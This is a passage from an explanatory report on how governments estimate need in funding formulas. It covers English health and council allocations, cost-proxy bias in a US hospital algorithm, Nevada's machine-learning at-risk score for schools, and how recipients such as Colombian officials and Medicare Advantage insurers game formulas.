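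There is some evidence that this kind of adjustment is needed. In NHS England's *Response to feedback on the specialised services allocation methodology*, the committee accepted that its modelling may miss part of the extra burden of illness in disadvantaged areas. But avoidable deaths only partly capture that burden, because many mental illnesses and joint problems disable people without killing them. The 2022 review found that death rates accounted poorly for mental health need.

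The adjustment also moves less money than its size suggests. At the time of the review, a reserved share of about £9 billion redistributed only about £1 billion, because most of it went to places that would have received it anyway. The adjustment does not control how boards spend the money either. The reviewers spoke to a small group of the local bodies that then held the budgets, and these bodies were generally unfamiliar with the adjustment. An area that receives money because some residents go without care can therefore spend it on the people who already get care.

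### Council spending as a measure of need

Need is harder to measure for councils because their services leave fewer records of individual people. For 2026/27, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) introduced nine formulas to estimate what councils need to spend. One of them, the Foundation Formula, covers waste collection, planning, leisure, buses and most other services outside social care. It has separate versions for district council and county council services.

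The ministry originally planned to calculate each council's average spending per client between 2021/22 and 2023/24, adjust it for local costs, and regress it on deprivation. "Clients" meant residents, commuters and visitors. If spending per client rose with deprivation, the formula would treat more deprived areas as needing more.

The ministry commissioned two researchers at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute, to review the method. In *A technical peer review of MHCLG's suggested approach to allocating funding*, Ogden and Phillips (2025) identified a basic circularity. Councils can spend only what they have, and much of that depends on what the government gave them. If an earlier government gave generous grants to deprived areas, those areas spent more, and a regression would show that deprivation raises the need to spend. If a later government cut the grants,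 the same regression would show a smaller effect.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Council A has a deprivation score of 10 and council B has a score of 40. Before a round of cuts, A spends £130 per resident and B spends £220, so each extra point of deprivation goes with £3 of extra spending. After the cuts, the deprivation scores are the same, but A spends £120 and B spends £165, so each extra point goes with £1.50. A formula based on the earlier year gives B 69% more per resident than A, while a formula based on the later year gives it 38% more.

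MHCLG's *Government response to the Fair Funding Review 2.0* acknowledges that cuts to English grants in the 2010s fell disproportionately on areas less able to raise their own revenue. Ogden and Phillips argued that using spending data from after the cuts builds those cuts into future estimates of need. It also implies that the government thinks funding was broadly fair in the years it chose. They recommended that the ministry explain and justify its choice of years, use other years if it thought those fairer, or openly use judgement to set the weight given to deprivation.

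The ministry told its critics that the weight was "statistically derived" and "not a matter of judgement", but this is true only of the last step, in which the regression produces one answer from the chosen years, deprivation index and other variables. Each of those choices can change the answer, and Ogden and Phillips found no objective way to make them.

#### What the final method changed

MHCLG's *Foundation Formula technical note* (2026), published on 9 February, gives the final method. The ministry adopted several of the reviewers' corrections but still used spending from the same years.

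| | Method under review in mid-2025 | Final method, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of spending | 2021/22 to 2023/24 | 2021/22 to 2023/24 |
| Deprivation index | 2019 | 2025, with income measured after housing costs |
| Commuters and visitors | Counted the same as residents | Separate variable with its own estimated weight |
| People who commute out | Not subtracted | Subtracted from those who commute in |
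| Inflation between years | No adjustment | Adjusted to 2024/25 prices |
| Councils missing a year of accounts | Left out of the regression | Left out of the regression |
| Adjusted R-squared, two versions | 0.13 and 0.17 | 0.16 and 0.19 |

In the final version for district services, the estimated need to spend is about £114 per resident, plus £1.52 for each point on the deprivation index and about 31p for every thousand commuters and visitors who come in on an average day. With no net inflow, an area with a deprivation score of 10 would need about £129 per resident, and one with a score of 40 would need about £174, or 35% more. In the version for county services, the same gap in deprivation raises estimated need by 42%. The ministry then multiplies each figure by the area's projected population and adjusts it for local costs.

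Adjusted R-squared measures how much of the variation in spending the regression explains, with a small deduction for each variable it uses. A value of 0.16 means that deprivation and daytime visitors explain about 16% of the variation in spending per resident between councils. Ogden and Phillips called the earlier figures fairly weak and urged the ministry to be open about them. The final figures are slightly higher, but the two sets are not directly comparable because the ministry had switched from spending per client to spending per resident.

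The hospital model's 89.4% and the council model's lower figure reflect how closely each model reproduces past spending, not how well it measures need. If past spending was unfair, a regression that reproduced it perfectly would reproduce the unfairness too. A low figure could mean that the formula leaves out important needs, or that councils spent different amounts for reasons unrelated to need, such as local politics or a history of generous grants. To find out which, the ministry would have to compare the quality of services in different areas, as the reviewers suggested.

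#### People who are underserved

The council regressions have the same problem with underserved groups as the hospital model. The ministry considered including the share of residents with poor English or few qualifications. These characteristics might raise the cost of serving an area, but they can also stop people from using services. In that case, spending would be lower where more people struggled to get help, and the regression would underestimate need in those areas.

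The separate formula for children's services raised a similar question about ethnicity. Its developers found that a child of Indian ethnicity was about 40% less likely than a White British child to be registered as a "child in need", the legal category that entitles children to support. The gap could reflect less need, or social workers could be failing to identify need in some communities. Children from certain other backgrounds were more likely to be registered, which might reflect greater need or racial bias in the system. MHCLG explained that nobody could tell which explanations were right, so the government left ethnicity out of the formula.

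The health service kept ethnicity in its hospital model and set only the negative ethnicity weights to zero, so the model no longer directly penalises an area for having more residents from an underserved group. Leaving ethnicity out also avoids a direct penalty, but the same unequal records still determine the weights on deprivation and every other variable. Neither method measures how much help the children or patients missing from those records need.

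### Does machine learning escape the problem?

The regressions in both systems are already simple prediction models. Machine learning can fit more complicated patterns, such as a combination of illnesses that costs far more to treat than the same illnesses would separately. But if the target variable is still past cost or spending, the model only predicts the same flawed proxy more accurately.

More flexible models can make one of the existing corrections harder. In a simple regression, analysts can remove the effect of travel time by setting it to the national average. A machine-learning model that also has each patient's postcode might pick up the effect of a nearby hospital from the postcode instead, and the correction would not remove it.

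*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. A large American hospital used it to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs from insurance records, and race was not among its inputs. Patients whose scores were in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others with lower scores.

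The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but at the same level of illness, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs each year, partly because they had worse access to care. If the hospital had chosen automatic entrants so that Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill, the Black share would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

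The researchers then trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused much of the gap. It doesn't prove that chronic conditions are the right target. Doctors have to diagnose a condition before anyone can count it, so the count misses the conditions of people who never see a doctor.

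The English hospital model also predicts cost, but it sets budgets for whole areas rather than choosing individual patients. The health service also charges patients little or nothing for most care, which removes one reason why poorer people might use less of it. Still, the model's negative figures for some ethnic groups show that unequal use can affect a tax-funded system too.

#### Phone records in Togo

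Machine learning may help more where officials have almost no records. When the pandemic reached Togo in 2020, the government wanted to send cash to its poorest people but had no up-to-date register of household incomes. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped the government find these people without one. They used satellite images and survey data to identify the poorest districts. Within those districts, a model estimated each phone subscriber's standard of living from patterns of phone use, such as the number and timing of calls. The researchers had trained the model on several thousand people whose living conditions they had surveyed.

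The main test was how many poor people each method would wrongly leave out. The phone method made 4% to 21% fewer of these errors than the geographic options the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest districts. But it made 9% to 35% more than methods that would have required a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

Togo's model avoided the circularity in the English formulas because its target came from a survey of how people lived rather than from what the government had previously spent on them. Part of the gain came from this better target, which a simple regression could also have used. The phone data allowed the survey's results to be extended to people who had not been interviewed, but not to people without phones, who might well be among the poorest.

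*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) later compared the phone method in Bangladesh with two established alternatives, nominations by neighbours and a proxy means test, which scores households on visible signs of wealth such as housing and possessions. The proxy means test was the most accurate. The phone method was cheaper because nobody had to visit every home, so it could offer better value in a programme that screened many people and had little to give each one. This case for phone data is much weaker in a rich country that already collects detailed records.

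#### A choice of targets for English GPs

The formula that sets payments to GP practices in England estimates workload from the length of appointments. It relies on 2004 data from fewer than 5% of practices, according to Policy@Manchester (2026). The government began a review in October 2025 that was still under way the following April, giving England a chance to reconsider what its models predict.

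The medical magazine Pulse Today published the review's aims, which include alternatives to estimating need from past use. One is to estimate it from individual patient records. Another is to predict it "normatively" from data on the population's health. This would mean deciding what care people with given conditions ought to receive and funding that amount, whether or not they had received it before. A third would combine the two.

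The normative approach is the most direct answer to the circularity, and matches Bradshaw's idea of need as an expert standard. Machine learning could help, for example by predicting how many people in each area have undiagnosed diabetes, but experts would have to decide how many appointments a person with diabetes should get. The government would also need surveys or screening programmes that find undiagnosed people, because a model trained only on existing diagnoses would again miss them.

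### People missing from the count

Even a perfect need weight gives the wrong budget if the population figure is wrong. England's health formula counts patients on GP lists, so it includes some people who have moved abroad and leaves out everyone who never registered. The committee considered an adjustment for unregistered people, but NHS England reports that it had no reliable data on how many there were in each area or how much care they needed.

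The 2022 review tried an adjustment for groups who have poor health and are less likely to register. The adjustment had a very small effect on boards' budgets, and the review recommended against it. The effect might be small because these groups are small or spread fairly evenly between areas, or because the available data are weakest for them. An effect that is small for a board with a million or more residents could be large for a single clinic that serves many homeless people.

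The data can miss people in two ways. Someone who is on the list but never gets care still counts toward the area's population, but the area appears to have lower costs, so its need weight may fall. If someone is not on the list, the area's population figure is too low and it loses money, as district B did in the earlier example of uncounted migrants.

Censuses contain such errors too, and the errors affect some groups more than others. After the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau estimated from a follow-up survey that it had missed about 5% of Hispanic residents and 3.3% of Black residents on balance, while counting about 1.6% too many non-Hispanic White residents. Grants based on population would therefore tend to give areas with large Hispanic or Black populations less than their share.

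*Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (Steed, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how errors of this general kind affect Title I, an American programme that gives school districts well over $10 billion a year according to how many poor children live there. Those counts are estimates with known margins of error. The researchers simulated many versions of the data, each with errors of a realistic size, ran the grant formula on each and compared the results with the grants that error-free data would have produced.

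On average, error already in the data caused some districts to lose a total of about $1.06 billion. In simulations, adding random noise to the published figures to protect privacy increased those losses by only about $50 million, though critics at the time worried about the error it would introduce.

The programme's rules can prevent random errors from cancelling out over time. One type of Title I grant goes only to districts where more than 15% of children are poor, or where more than 6,500 children are. Suppose a small district has a true rate of 15.5% but an estimated rate of 14.5%. It loses the whole grant, while a district whose rate falls from 25% to 24% loses only a little money. The researchers found that the losses particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups, and that changes to the rules, such as averaging several years of data, could reduce the disparities without a better census.

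### Is a flawed measure better than equal shares?

Giving every area the same amount per resident because of these errors would still rely on an estimate, namely that every area has a need weight of 1.0. In the 2022 hospital model, the weights of 106 English areas ranged from 0.81 to 1.30. If those weights were right, equal shares would give the area with the lowest need about 23% too much and the area with the highest need about 23% too little.

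The estimates improve on equal shares only if their errors are typically smaller than the real differences in need. Suppose true weights vary around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.15, which puts about two-thirds of areas between 0.85 and 1.15. Equal shares then have an average squared error of 0.15², or 0.0225. If the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, their average squared error is 0.01, less than half as much. If the standard deviation of their errors is 0.20, their average squared error is 0.04, and equal shares do better.

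Even in that last case, the government should not ignore the estimates, because it could move each area part of the way from 1.0 towards its estimated weight. The best fraction here is 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.04), or 36%, which reduces the average squared error to 0.0144, lower than using the estimates in full or ignoring them. An area with an estimated weight of 1.5 would then get a weight of 1.18. Differences between areas should therefore be smaller when the measure is noisy, but equal shares would be justified only if the measure were worthless.

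This reasoning assumes that the errors are random. If a formula consistently underestimates need in places where people struggle to get care, moving part of the way towards its estimates will not correct the bias. An area with a true weight of 1.2 and an estimated weight of 0.9 would be better off with equal shares. The strongest evidence of such bias concerns particular groups, such as the Black patients in the American hospital. For whole areas, the formulas do detect large differences in age and recorded illness, so the bias would have to be severe to make equal shares the better choice overall, though the people it harms could still be among those with the greatest need.

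The other alternative is to leave the decision to a minister or official. Someone who knows an area may notice needs missing from the data, but also has to rely on some evidence about the rest of the country, and may have political reasons to favour certain places. A written formula at least gives outsiders something specific to check. Ogden and Phillips, who made the case about circular spending data, still judged the ministry's overall model reasonable and a "very substantial improvement" on the system England had used before. They were also able to find errors in how it counted commuters and adjusted for inflation, and the ministry corrected both before the new formula took effect.

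## What happened when Nevada used a prediction to fund schools?

Nevada was the first American state to put a machine-learning prediction into its school funding formula, which it began introducing in 2022. The model predicts how likely each pupil is to graduate on time, and school districts receive extra money for the pupils least likely to do so. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the prediction for WestEd, a research organisation that also advises the state on school funding.

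Nevada gives districts a base amount for each pupil, which was $9,414 in the 2025 fiscal year. It adds 0.45 of the base for an English learner, 0.35 for an "at-risk" pupil and 0.12 for a gifted one. Special education has its own funding. A pupil who fits several categories receives only the largest addition. An at-risk pupil therefore brings a district an extra $3,294, but one who is also learning English brings an extra $4,236, with nothing added for being at risk.

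### From free lunches to a predicted risk

The state originally planned to count every pupil eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches as at risk. This measure is easy to understand, but it includes some pupils who aren't poor and misses some who are. A school with many poor families can register everyone for free meals, so children from richer families count too. Some poor families qualify but never apply, especially once their children reach high school. In 2023/24, 82% of Nevada's pupils were eligible. The Commission on School Funding (2024), which advises the state on the formula, called the measure "overly broad".

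The State Board of Education commissioned an alternative from Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company whose software holds the state's pupil records. The Graduation Related Analytic Data score, or GRAD score, affects budgets in four steps:

1. A model compares a pupil's records with those of earlier pupils and predicts how likely the pupil is to graduate on time.
2. The pupil gets a score between 50 and 150, where a lower number means a higher risk. The score can change daily, according to Education Week's *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (2024).
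3. On about 1 October, the state education department finds the score that marks off the lowest fifth of pupils statewide. It then counts the pupils in each district at or below that score.
4. The department leaves out pupils whom English learner or special education funding already covers, and pays districts for the rest in the following school year.

The inputs cover academic results, attendance, behaviour, home life and family finances. Tanner and colleagues put the number of inputs at about 70, while Education Week counted 75, including household size and how often pupils and parents log in to the website that shows grades.

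State law (Nevada Legislature, 2026) defines an at-risk pupil as one in the fifth of pupils who most need help to graduate. The law lets the State Board choose the measure. The board adopted the GRAD score, and Infinite Campus decided how the score weighs a pupil's records. The board can replace the score on its own, but only legislators can change the one-fifth cutoff.

### A fixed number of needy pupils

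The number of pupils who attract at-risk money fell by more than three-quarters.

| Pupils | When | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| 271,618 | Before the change | Pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunch |
| 66,674 | 2022 projection | Pupils whom the new method would fund |
| 63,047 | 2022/23 | Pupils in the lowest fifth of GRAD scores |
| 60,793 | 2023/24 | Pupils in the lowest fifth of GRAD scores |

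The first two figures come from *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students*, by Educate Nevada Now, a group that campaigns for more school funding. The last two come from Tanner and colleagues. The free-lunch figure and the two later counts are broadly comparable because they all leave out pupils covered by another category.

Those exclusions also explain how a fifth of the state's pupils can be only about 60,000. Nevada had roughly 500,000 pupils, so the lowest fifth contained about 100,000. Of them, 21% were English learners and 20% had special education plans. Excluding both groups would leave about 59,000 pupils if no pupil were in both, or 79,000 if the groups overlapped as much as possible.

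The 20% cutoff fixes the size of the at-risk group before the model makes any predictions. A fifth of pupils would still be classed as at risk if every pupil became much more likely to graduate, and the number would not rise if a recession made things worse for everyone. The model determines only which pupils are in the group, and therefore which districts get the money. Even if it ranks pupils correctly, its ranking is not evidence that 20% of them need extra help, rather than 10% or 40%.

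With fewer pupils to cover, the state could pay more for each. The extra amount rose from about $300 to almost $3,000 per at-risk pupil, according to The Nevada Independent, a news site. Splitting the same sum among a quarter as many pupils would have raised it to only about $1,200 each, so the total must also have grown about two and a half times. Educate Nevada Now accepted that spreading the existing money across all low-income pupils would leave little for each, and that a model could help the state start with the neediest. But it objected that the state had no plan to fund the others later.

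Some schools with many poor pupils received almost no at-risk money. In testimony to the commission, Educate Nevada Now (2024) described a school where every pupil qualified for free or reduced-price lunch but the school received at-risk money for only one. Another school received it for only 45 of its about 2,000 pupils, though at least 1,300 were verifiably poor. A campaign group chose these extreme examples, and they don't count pupils funded under other categories. Some of these schools' pupils may have been poor but likely to graduate.

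Poor records are another possible cause. According to a report described by The Nevada Independent, some principals did not know what the factors were and so might not have been entering the right data. A school could then lose money because of its record-keeping, much as English areas did when their hospitals recorded too few diagnoses.

### Does the score find the right pupils?

Tanner and colleagues found that pupils in the lowest fifth did much worse than others in state tests about seven months later. In English, 60% of them scored at the lowest of four levels, compared with 26% of other pupils. In maths the figures were 70% and 32%. The score also overlaps with older measures of disadvantage. Among pupils in the lowest fifth, 74% were eligible for free lunches because their families already received certain kinds of public assistance (known as "direct certification"), compared with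 34% of other pupils.

The score therefore probably identifies pupils who are struggling. But its inputs include earlier test scores and family finances, so some of the agreement comes from how the score is calculated. Tanner and colleagues argue that the score targets money more precisely, which assumes that it predicts graduation accurately, but they did not compare its predictions with who later graduated. The state could feasibly test this for older pupils, but for a six-year-old it would have to wait about 12 years.

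The same test results also support the critics. Only 39% of pupils at the lowest level in English, and 38% of those at the lowest level in maths, were in the lowest fifth of GRAD scores. Even a better model could have included at most about half of the lowest-level maths pupils, because 41% of all pupils were at that level and the list was limited to 20%.

According to Educate Nevada Now, the education department justified leaving out most poor pupils partly by pointing out that 80% of those eligible for free or reduced-price lunch graduated. The group replied that Nevada no longer required pupils to show proficiency to graduate. Only 18% of eligible pupils in grades 3 to 8 were proficient in maths. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because they disagree about what the prediction should target. A poor pupil who is likely to graduate needs less extra help if the goal is a diploma,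 but most poor pupils need it if the goal is to learn maths. The department's choice fits the law, which refers to help "to graduate", but legislators could choose a more demanding goal.

#### Race and gender

The score placed 46% of Black pupils in the lowest fifth, compared with 23% of Hispanic, 9% of White and 4% of Asian pupils. It placed 24% of boys and 17% of girls there. Schools receive money for pupils with low scores, so these gaps direct more help to Black pupils, whereas the American hospital's algorithm kept many sick Black patients out of a programme. The label might still harm pupils if teachers came to expect less of them.

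Whether 46% is the right figure depends on two things the evaluation did not test: how many Black pupils would fail to graduate on time without extra help, and whether the score is equally accurate for every group.

When WestEd presented its findings in November 2025, the higher rate for boys led to a debate about using gender as an input, including the legal and ethical concerns, according to the Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025). Without gender as an input, a boy and a girl with otherwise identical records would get the same score. Boys and girls as groups would probably still have different rates, because the model would also use discipline records, attendance and grades, which can differ by gender. Removing race has the same limit, as the hospital's algorithm did not use race and still produced a large racial gap.

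Removing an input can also make a prediction less accurate. If boys graduate less often than girls with the same records, a model that ignores gender will underestimate boys' risk and direct too little money to them. Nevada would have to decide whether treating boys and girls with the same records equally matters more than accuracy.

### Why a stable total hid so much movement

Between 2022/23 and 2023/24, the number of pupils who attracted at-risk money fell by only 3.6%. Yet almost half of the 2022/23 pupils dropped off the list, and nearly as many new ones joined it. Percentages in this table are shares of the 63,047 pupils in 2022/23.

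| Reason | Left the list | Joined the list | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD score crossed the cut-off | 16,984 (27%) | 19,055 (30%) | +2,071 |
| Pupil left or entered the state's public schools | 10,428 (17%) | 7,361 (12%) | −3,067 |
| Pupil changed funding category | 1,996 (3%) | 738 (1%) | −1,258 |
| Total | 29,408 (47%) | 27,154 (43%) | −2,254 |

The total stayed stable because the rule selects pupils by rank. When one pupil rises out of the lowest fifth, another takes their place. The size of that fifth changes only if total enrolment does, though the number of pupils who attract funding also depends on how many another category covers.

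A district's count has no such stability, because its pupils are ranked against those in every other district. Washoe County, which includes Reno, had 5,057 at-risk pupils in the first year and lost 1,833 of them, or 36%. Score changes accounted for 981 of the loss, and departures and category changes for the rest. At $3,294 each, 1,833 pupils bring a district about $6 million a year. Some of the pupils whose scores changed may have done better at school. Others may have done no better but left the lowest fifth because enough pupils elsewhere, such as in Las Vegas, entered it.

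Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, had 85% of the state's at-risk pupils. It gained 3,529 at-risk pupils through score changes and lost 3,578 for other reasons, a net loss of 49. Small districts had the largest percentage changes. Lincoln County went from 43 at-risk pupils to 70, and Douglas County from 171 to 98.

In May 2026, Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* reported that Clark County's school district had lost $36 million in at-risk funding in the latest school year. At the 2025 rate, that would fund almost 11,000 pupils, or about a fifth of the district's 2022/23 at-risk count. The group did not explain how much of the loss came from scores rather than falling enrolment.

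Districts get some warning, because each year's money depends on the previous October's count. But schools therefore receive money for last year's list of pupils, some of whom have since left. A school that wants to spend the money on the listed pupils has to expect the list to change every year, and it may have hired staff for a programme it can no longer afford.

#### Would direct certification be steadier?

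Educate Nevada Now wants the state to fund every directly certified pupil instead. Tanner and colleagues compared direct certification with the GRAD score over the same period. Under direct certification, 28% of the first year's pupils would have left the list, compared with 47% under the GRAD score, and Washoe's count would have fallen by 7% instead of 36%. Direct certification was steadier in eight of the 11 districts with data for both measures.

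Part of the advantage comes from covering more pupils. Slightly more pupils would have lost direct certification (17,443) than lost at-risk status because of their GRAD scores, but they were a smaller share of their list, which had about 150,000 pupils. Educate Nevada Now estimated that fewer pupils would qualify, between 90,000 and 100,000.

In fiscal 2025, at-risk funding was about $200 million. Dividing it among 150,000 pupils would give about $1,300 each, a weight of 0.14 instead of 0.35. A school that lost one eligible pupil would lose $1,300 instead of $3,294, so its budget would be steadier, but it would have less to spend on each pupil in serious trouble. Keeping the weight at 0.35 would cost almost $300 million more a year. Direct certification could not replace the score by itself under current law, because it covers 42% of the state's pupils and the law allows only a fifth to qualify.

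### Does a high risk mean that help will work?

The GRAD score predicts what will happen to pupils in their present circumstances, including any help they already receive. Suppose a pupil has a 50% chance of graduating on time without a tutor and an 80% chance with one. Once the tutoring starts to improve the pupil's grades and attendance, the prediction should move towards 80%. The pupil may then leave the lowest fifth, in which case the school loses the $3,294 that paid for the tutor. If the tutoring stops, the pupil's chance of graduating on time may fall back towards 50%.

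Educate Nevada Now calls this "punishing success". It cites a principal whose school had worked hard to keep a homeless pupil on track but received no at-risk money for that pupil. An earlier state grant for struggling pupils had a similar flaw. One school lost the grant after its results improved, and its principal said some parents had asked why the school should not let things slide for a year to get the money back. A school could also try to lower its pupils' scores by manipulating the data.

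No one knows how often schools lose money because their pupils improved. The 16,984 pupils who left the list through score changes include some who improved and some who left because pupils with lower scores took their place. Chance also plays a part, because the state uses the score from a single day. A pupil who had a bad September may be in the lowest fifth on 1 October and back to normal by the next year without any help. For the same reason, the state cannot assume that the money worked when a pupil leaves the list.

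Direct certification avoids this penalty because a pupil's better grades do not change whether the family receives public assistance. Its disadvantage is that the state keeps paying the same amount for poor pupils who are doing well.

Even a perfect prediction of failure would leave out capacity to benefit. Tanner and colleagues provide some evidence on how much at-risk pupils gain from help, although they did not measure the effect of the at-risk money itself. Nevada rates schools from one to five stars, and a one-star school receives a package of extra support. The researchers compared schools just below the cut-off for a second star with schools just above it. The two groups should be similar in other ways, so a difference in later test results is probably due to the package. Effects are in standard deviations of pupils' scores:

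| Pupils | Effect on maths | Effect on English |
|---|---|---|
| All pupils, statewide | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| All pupils, Clark County | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| At-risk pupils, Clark County | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In Clark County, the support appeared to help at-risk pupils less than it helped pupils in general. Tanner and colleagues suggested that pupils who are far behind may need more than a whole-school programme, or may already have been getting intensive help elsewhere. The evidence is fairly weak. Only the maths result for all Clark County pupils was significant at the 1% level. For at-risk pupils, the effect on maths was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the effect on English was not significant even at that level. The researchers did not report a test of whether the gap between at-risk pupils and others could be due to chance.

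These results don't justify taking money from the pupils at greatest risk, because individual tutoring might help them more than the one-star package did. To find out, Nevada could randomly choose which schools get a new programme first and compare how much high-risk and lower-risk pupils gain.

### What the secrecy prevents

The 0.35 weight and the rule about the lowest fifth are public, but how much each input contributes to a pupil's score is not. When commission members asked in March 2022 who had chosen certain cut-offs in the model and why, the education department said the information was "proprietary", according to Educate Nevada Now.

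Infinite Campus has an ordinary commercial reason to keep its method secret, since it sells the product to other states. Publishing the weights would also show schools which records to alter. But secrecy makes errors hard to find. Outside researchers could correct England's council formula only because they could read the method. A Nevada district that thinks the GRAD score gives too much weight to discipline records has no published method to check.

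The Nevada Independent reported that keeping the weights secret also makes it difficult for school leaders to tell which kind of help an at-risk pupil needs. If a pupil's score is low because of absences, the school might contact the family, and if the cause is failing grades, it might offer tutoring.

In November 2025, members of the commission proposed exploring an open index that would use fewer variables but match the GRAD score's accuracy. The idea is promising if the state builds and tests the index against actual graduation, because an index built only to reproduce the GRAD score would copy its mistakes. Testing would show how much accuracy, if any, the state would lose by using an open index. If the loss were small, there would be little reason to use a secret one.

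### Proposals for 2027

Nevada's Commission on School Funding, which advises the state, has wanted to remove the fixed fifth since at least March 2024, when it voted in favor of letting the State Board set the number of at-risk pupils every two years. The change needs a new law. In May 2026, the commission's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed it as one of four possible topics for the one bill that the commission may propose for the 2027 legislative session.

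The commission also looked for ways to make the yearly count less volatile. Its *Official Minutes Summary* (2026) records the options in January 2026, which included averaging two years or using the higher of the two. A two-year average would have reduced Washoe's 36% fall to 18% in the first year, with the rest following in the second if the count did not recover. Using the higher year would have postponed the whole loss, but the state would have had to either pay for more than a fifth of pupils or lower the amount for each.

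In April the commission voted instead to base both ordinary and weighted funding on a single count day in the current year, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Funding would then reflect the pupils a school has now, but districts would have less time to prepare if it fell. The commission also recommended protecting districts from enrolment losses beyond 3%. That protection is based on total enrolment, so a district could still lose a third of its at-risk pupils without qualifying.

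In April, the commission's working group on at-risk pupils held back its recommendations because it was waiting for data on what the current money had achieved, which it expected in June or July. A State Board subcommittee was separately testing other measures, including homelessness, foster care and direct certification.

Another proposal would let a pupil receive more than one weight. In February 2026 the commission supported this, except for special education, if the state provided more money. According to the commission's *Minutes Summary* (2026), 28% of weighted pupils fit more than one category, and paying every weight in full would cost about $200 million. An at-risk English learner would then bring in up to $7,531 instead of $4,236, although the commission was considering a discount where the two kinds of help overlap.

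Most of these changes would be easier with a larger budget. If legislators removed the one-fifth limit without adding money, the State Board would have to pay less for each at-risk pupil to count more of them. Sheehan, writing for a conservative news site, reported in *Nevada School Funding Panel Revives Push for Higher Property and Sales Taxes* (2026) that the commission had proposed tax changes worth $701 million to $1.8 billion a year. Raising taxes requires a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the governor-elect, Aaron Ford, had said he did not want to raise them.

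Legislators also had falling enrolment to consider. Hernandez (2026), in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*, reported that state and district officials were seeking steadier funding for districts with fewer pupils. A bill backed by Clark County's school district would lock base funding for the year to a single October count, according to Focal News' *Nevada Bill Would Lock School Funding to October Enrollment* (2026). The bill followed an emergency order that stopped $51.6 million in cuts that autumn. It would make base budgets more predictable but would not change how the state identifies at-risk pupils.

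## How do recipients game a needs formula?

Recipients of a needs-based budget can sometimes raise their share without becoming any needier. Gaming means changing data or behaviour to receive more money without a matching change in need. Suppose a formula pays schools an extra €3,000 for each pupil with a learning disability. A school could game it in four ways:

- It could report disabilities that pupils do not have.
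- It could assess every pupil who struggles with reading and give the label to borderline cases that it used to leave alone.
- It could hold back early help, so that more pupils fall far enough behind to qualify.
- It could concentrate on pupils who might earn the label and neglect those whose problems bring in no money.

False reporting is plainly dishonest. Relabelling is harder to judge, because some of the newly labelled pupils may need the help.

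### False answers in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Municipal officials interviewed households about their housing, utilities, schooling and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or less. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined interview records from 1994 to 2003 covering about 18 million people in urban areas.

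Municipal officials received the scoring formula sometime after July 1997. From 1998, the records showed a sharp drop in the number of people exactly at the cut-off score of 47, with many more just below it than just above. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not decide anyone's benefits, showed no such drop. In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers from which the program calculated the score.

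One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, researchers found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom fell below the cut-off.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimated that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of those who gained may have needed the insurance, since the average income at a score of 47 was only about $49 a month per family member, compared with $682 for scores of 75 and above. But they got it because someone had changed their answers, often for electoral reasons, and other poor families got no such favour.

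Households can also give false answers themselves. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an Indonesian study in which officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. The question led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem less wealthy.

### Diagnoses in American health insurance

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Just over half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer covers their care. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, adjusted by a risk score that rises with the member's recorded diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each service, and diagnoses do not affect most payments. Medicare Advantage insurers therefore have a much stronger reason to record every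 illness than providers in traditional Medicare do.

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated how much difference this makes. They looked at the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a local area, because private plans might attract healthier or sicker people, which would distort a direct comparison with traditional Medicare. If the area's average rises when more residents join private plans, the likely cause is how illnesses are recorded, since switching insurers does not make people sicker. They found that private plans gave their members risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. An earlier version of the study, described in UT News' *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), found the highest scores in doctor-owned plans.

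The latest official estimate comes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that private plan members' scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. By law, the government must cut private plans' scores by at least 5.9% to offset this. A member who would have scored 1.00 in traditional Medicare therefore scores about 1.10 in a private plan, and the cut reduces that to about 1.04. MedPAC expects the remaining difference to cost $22 billion this year.

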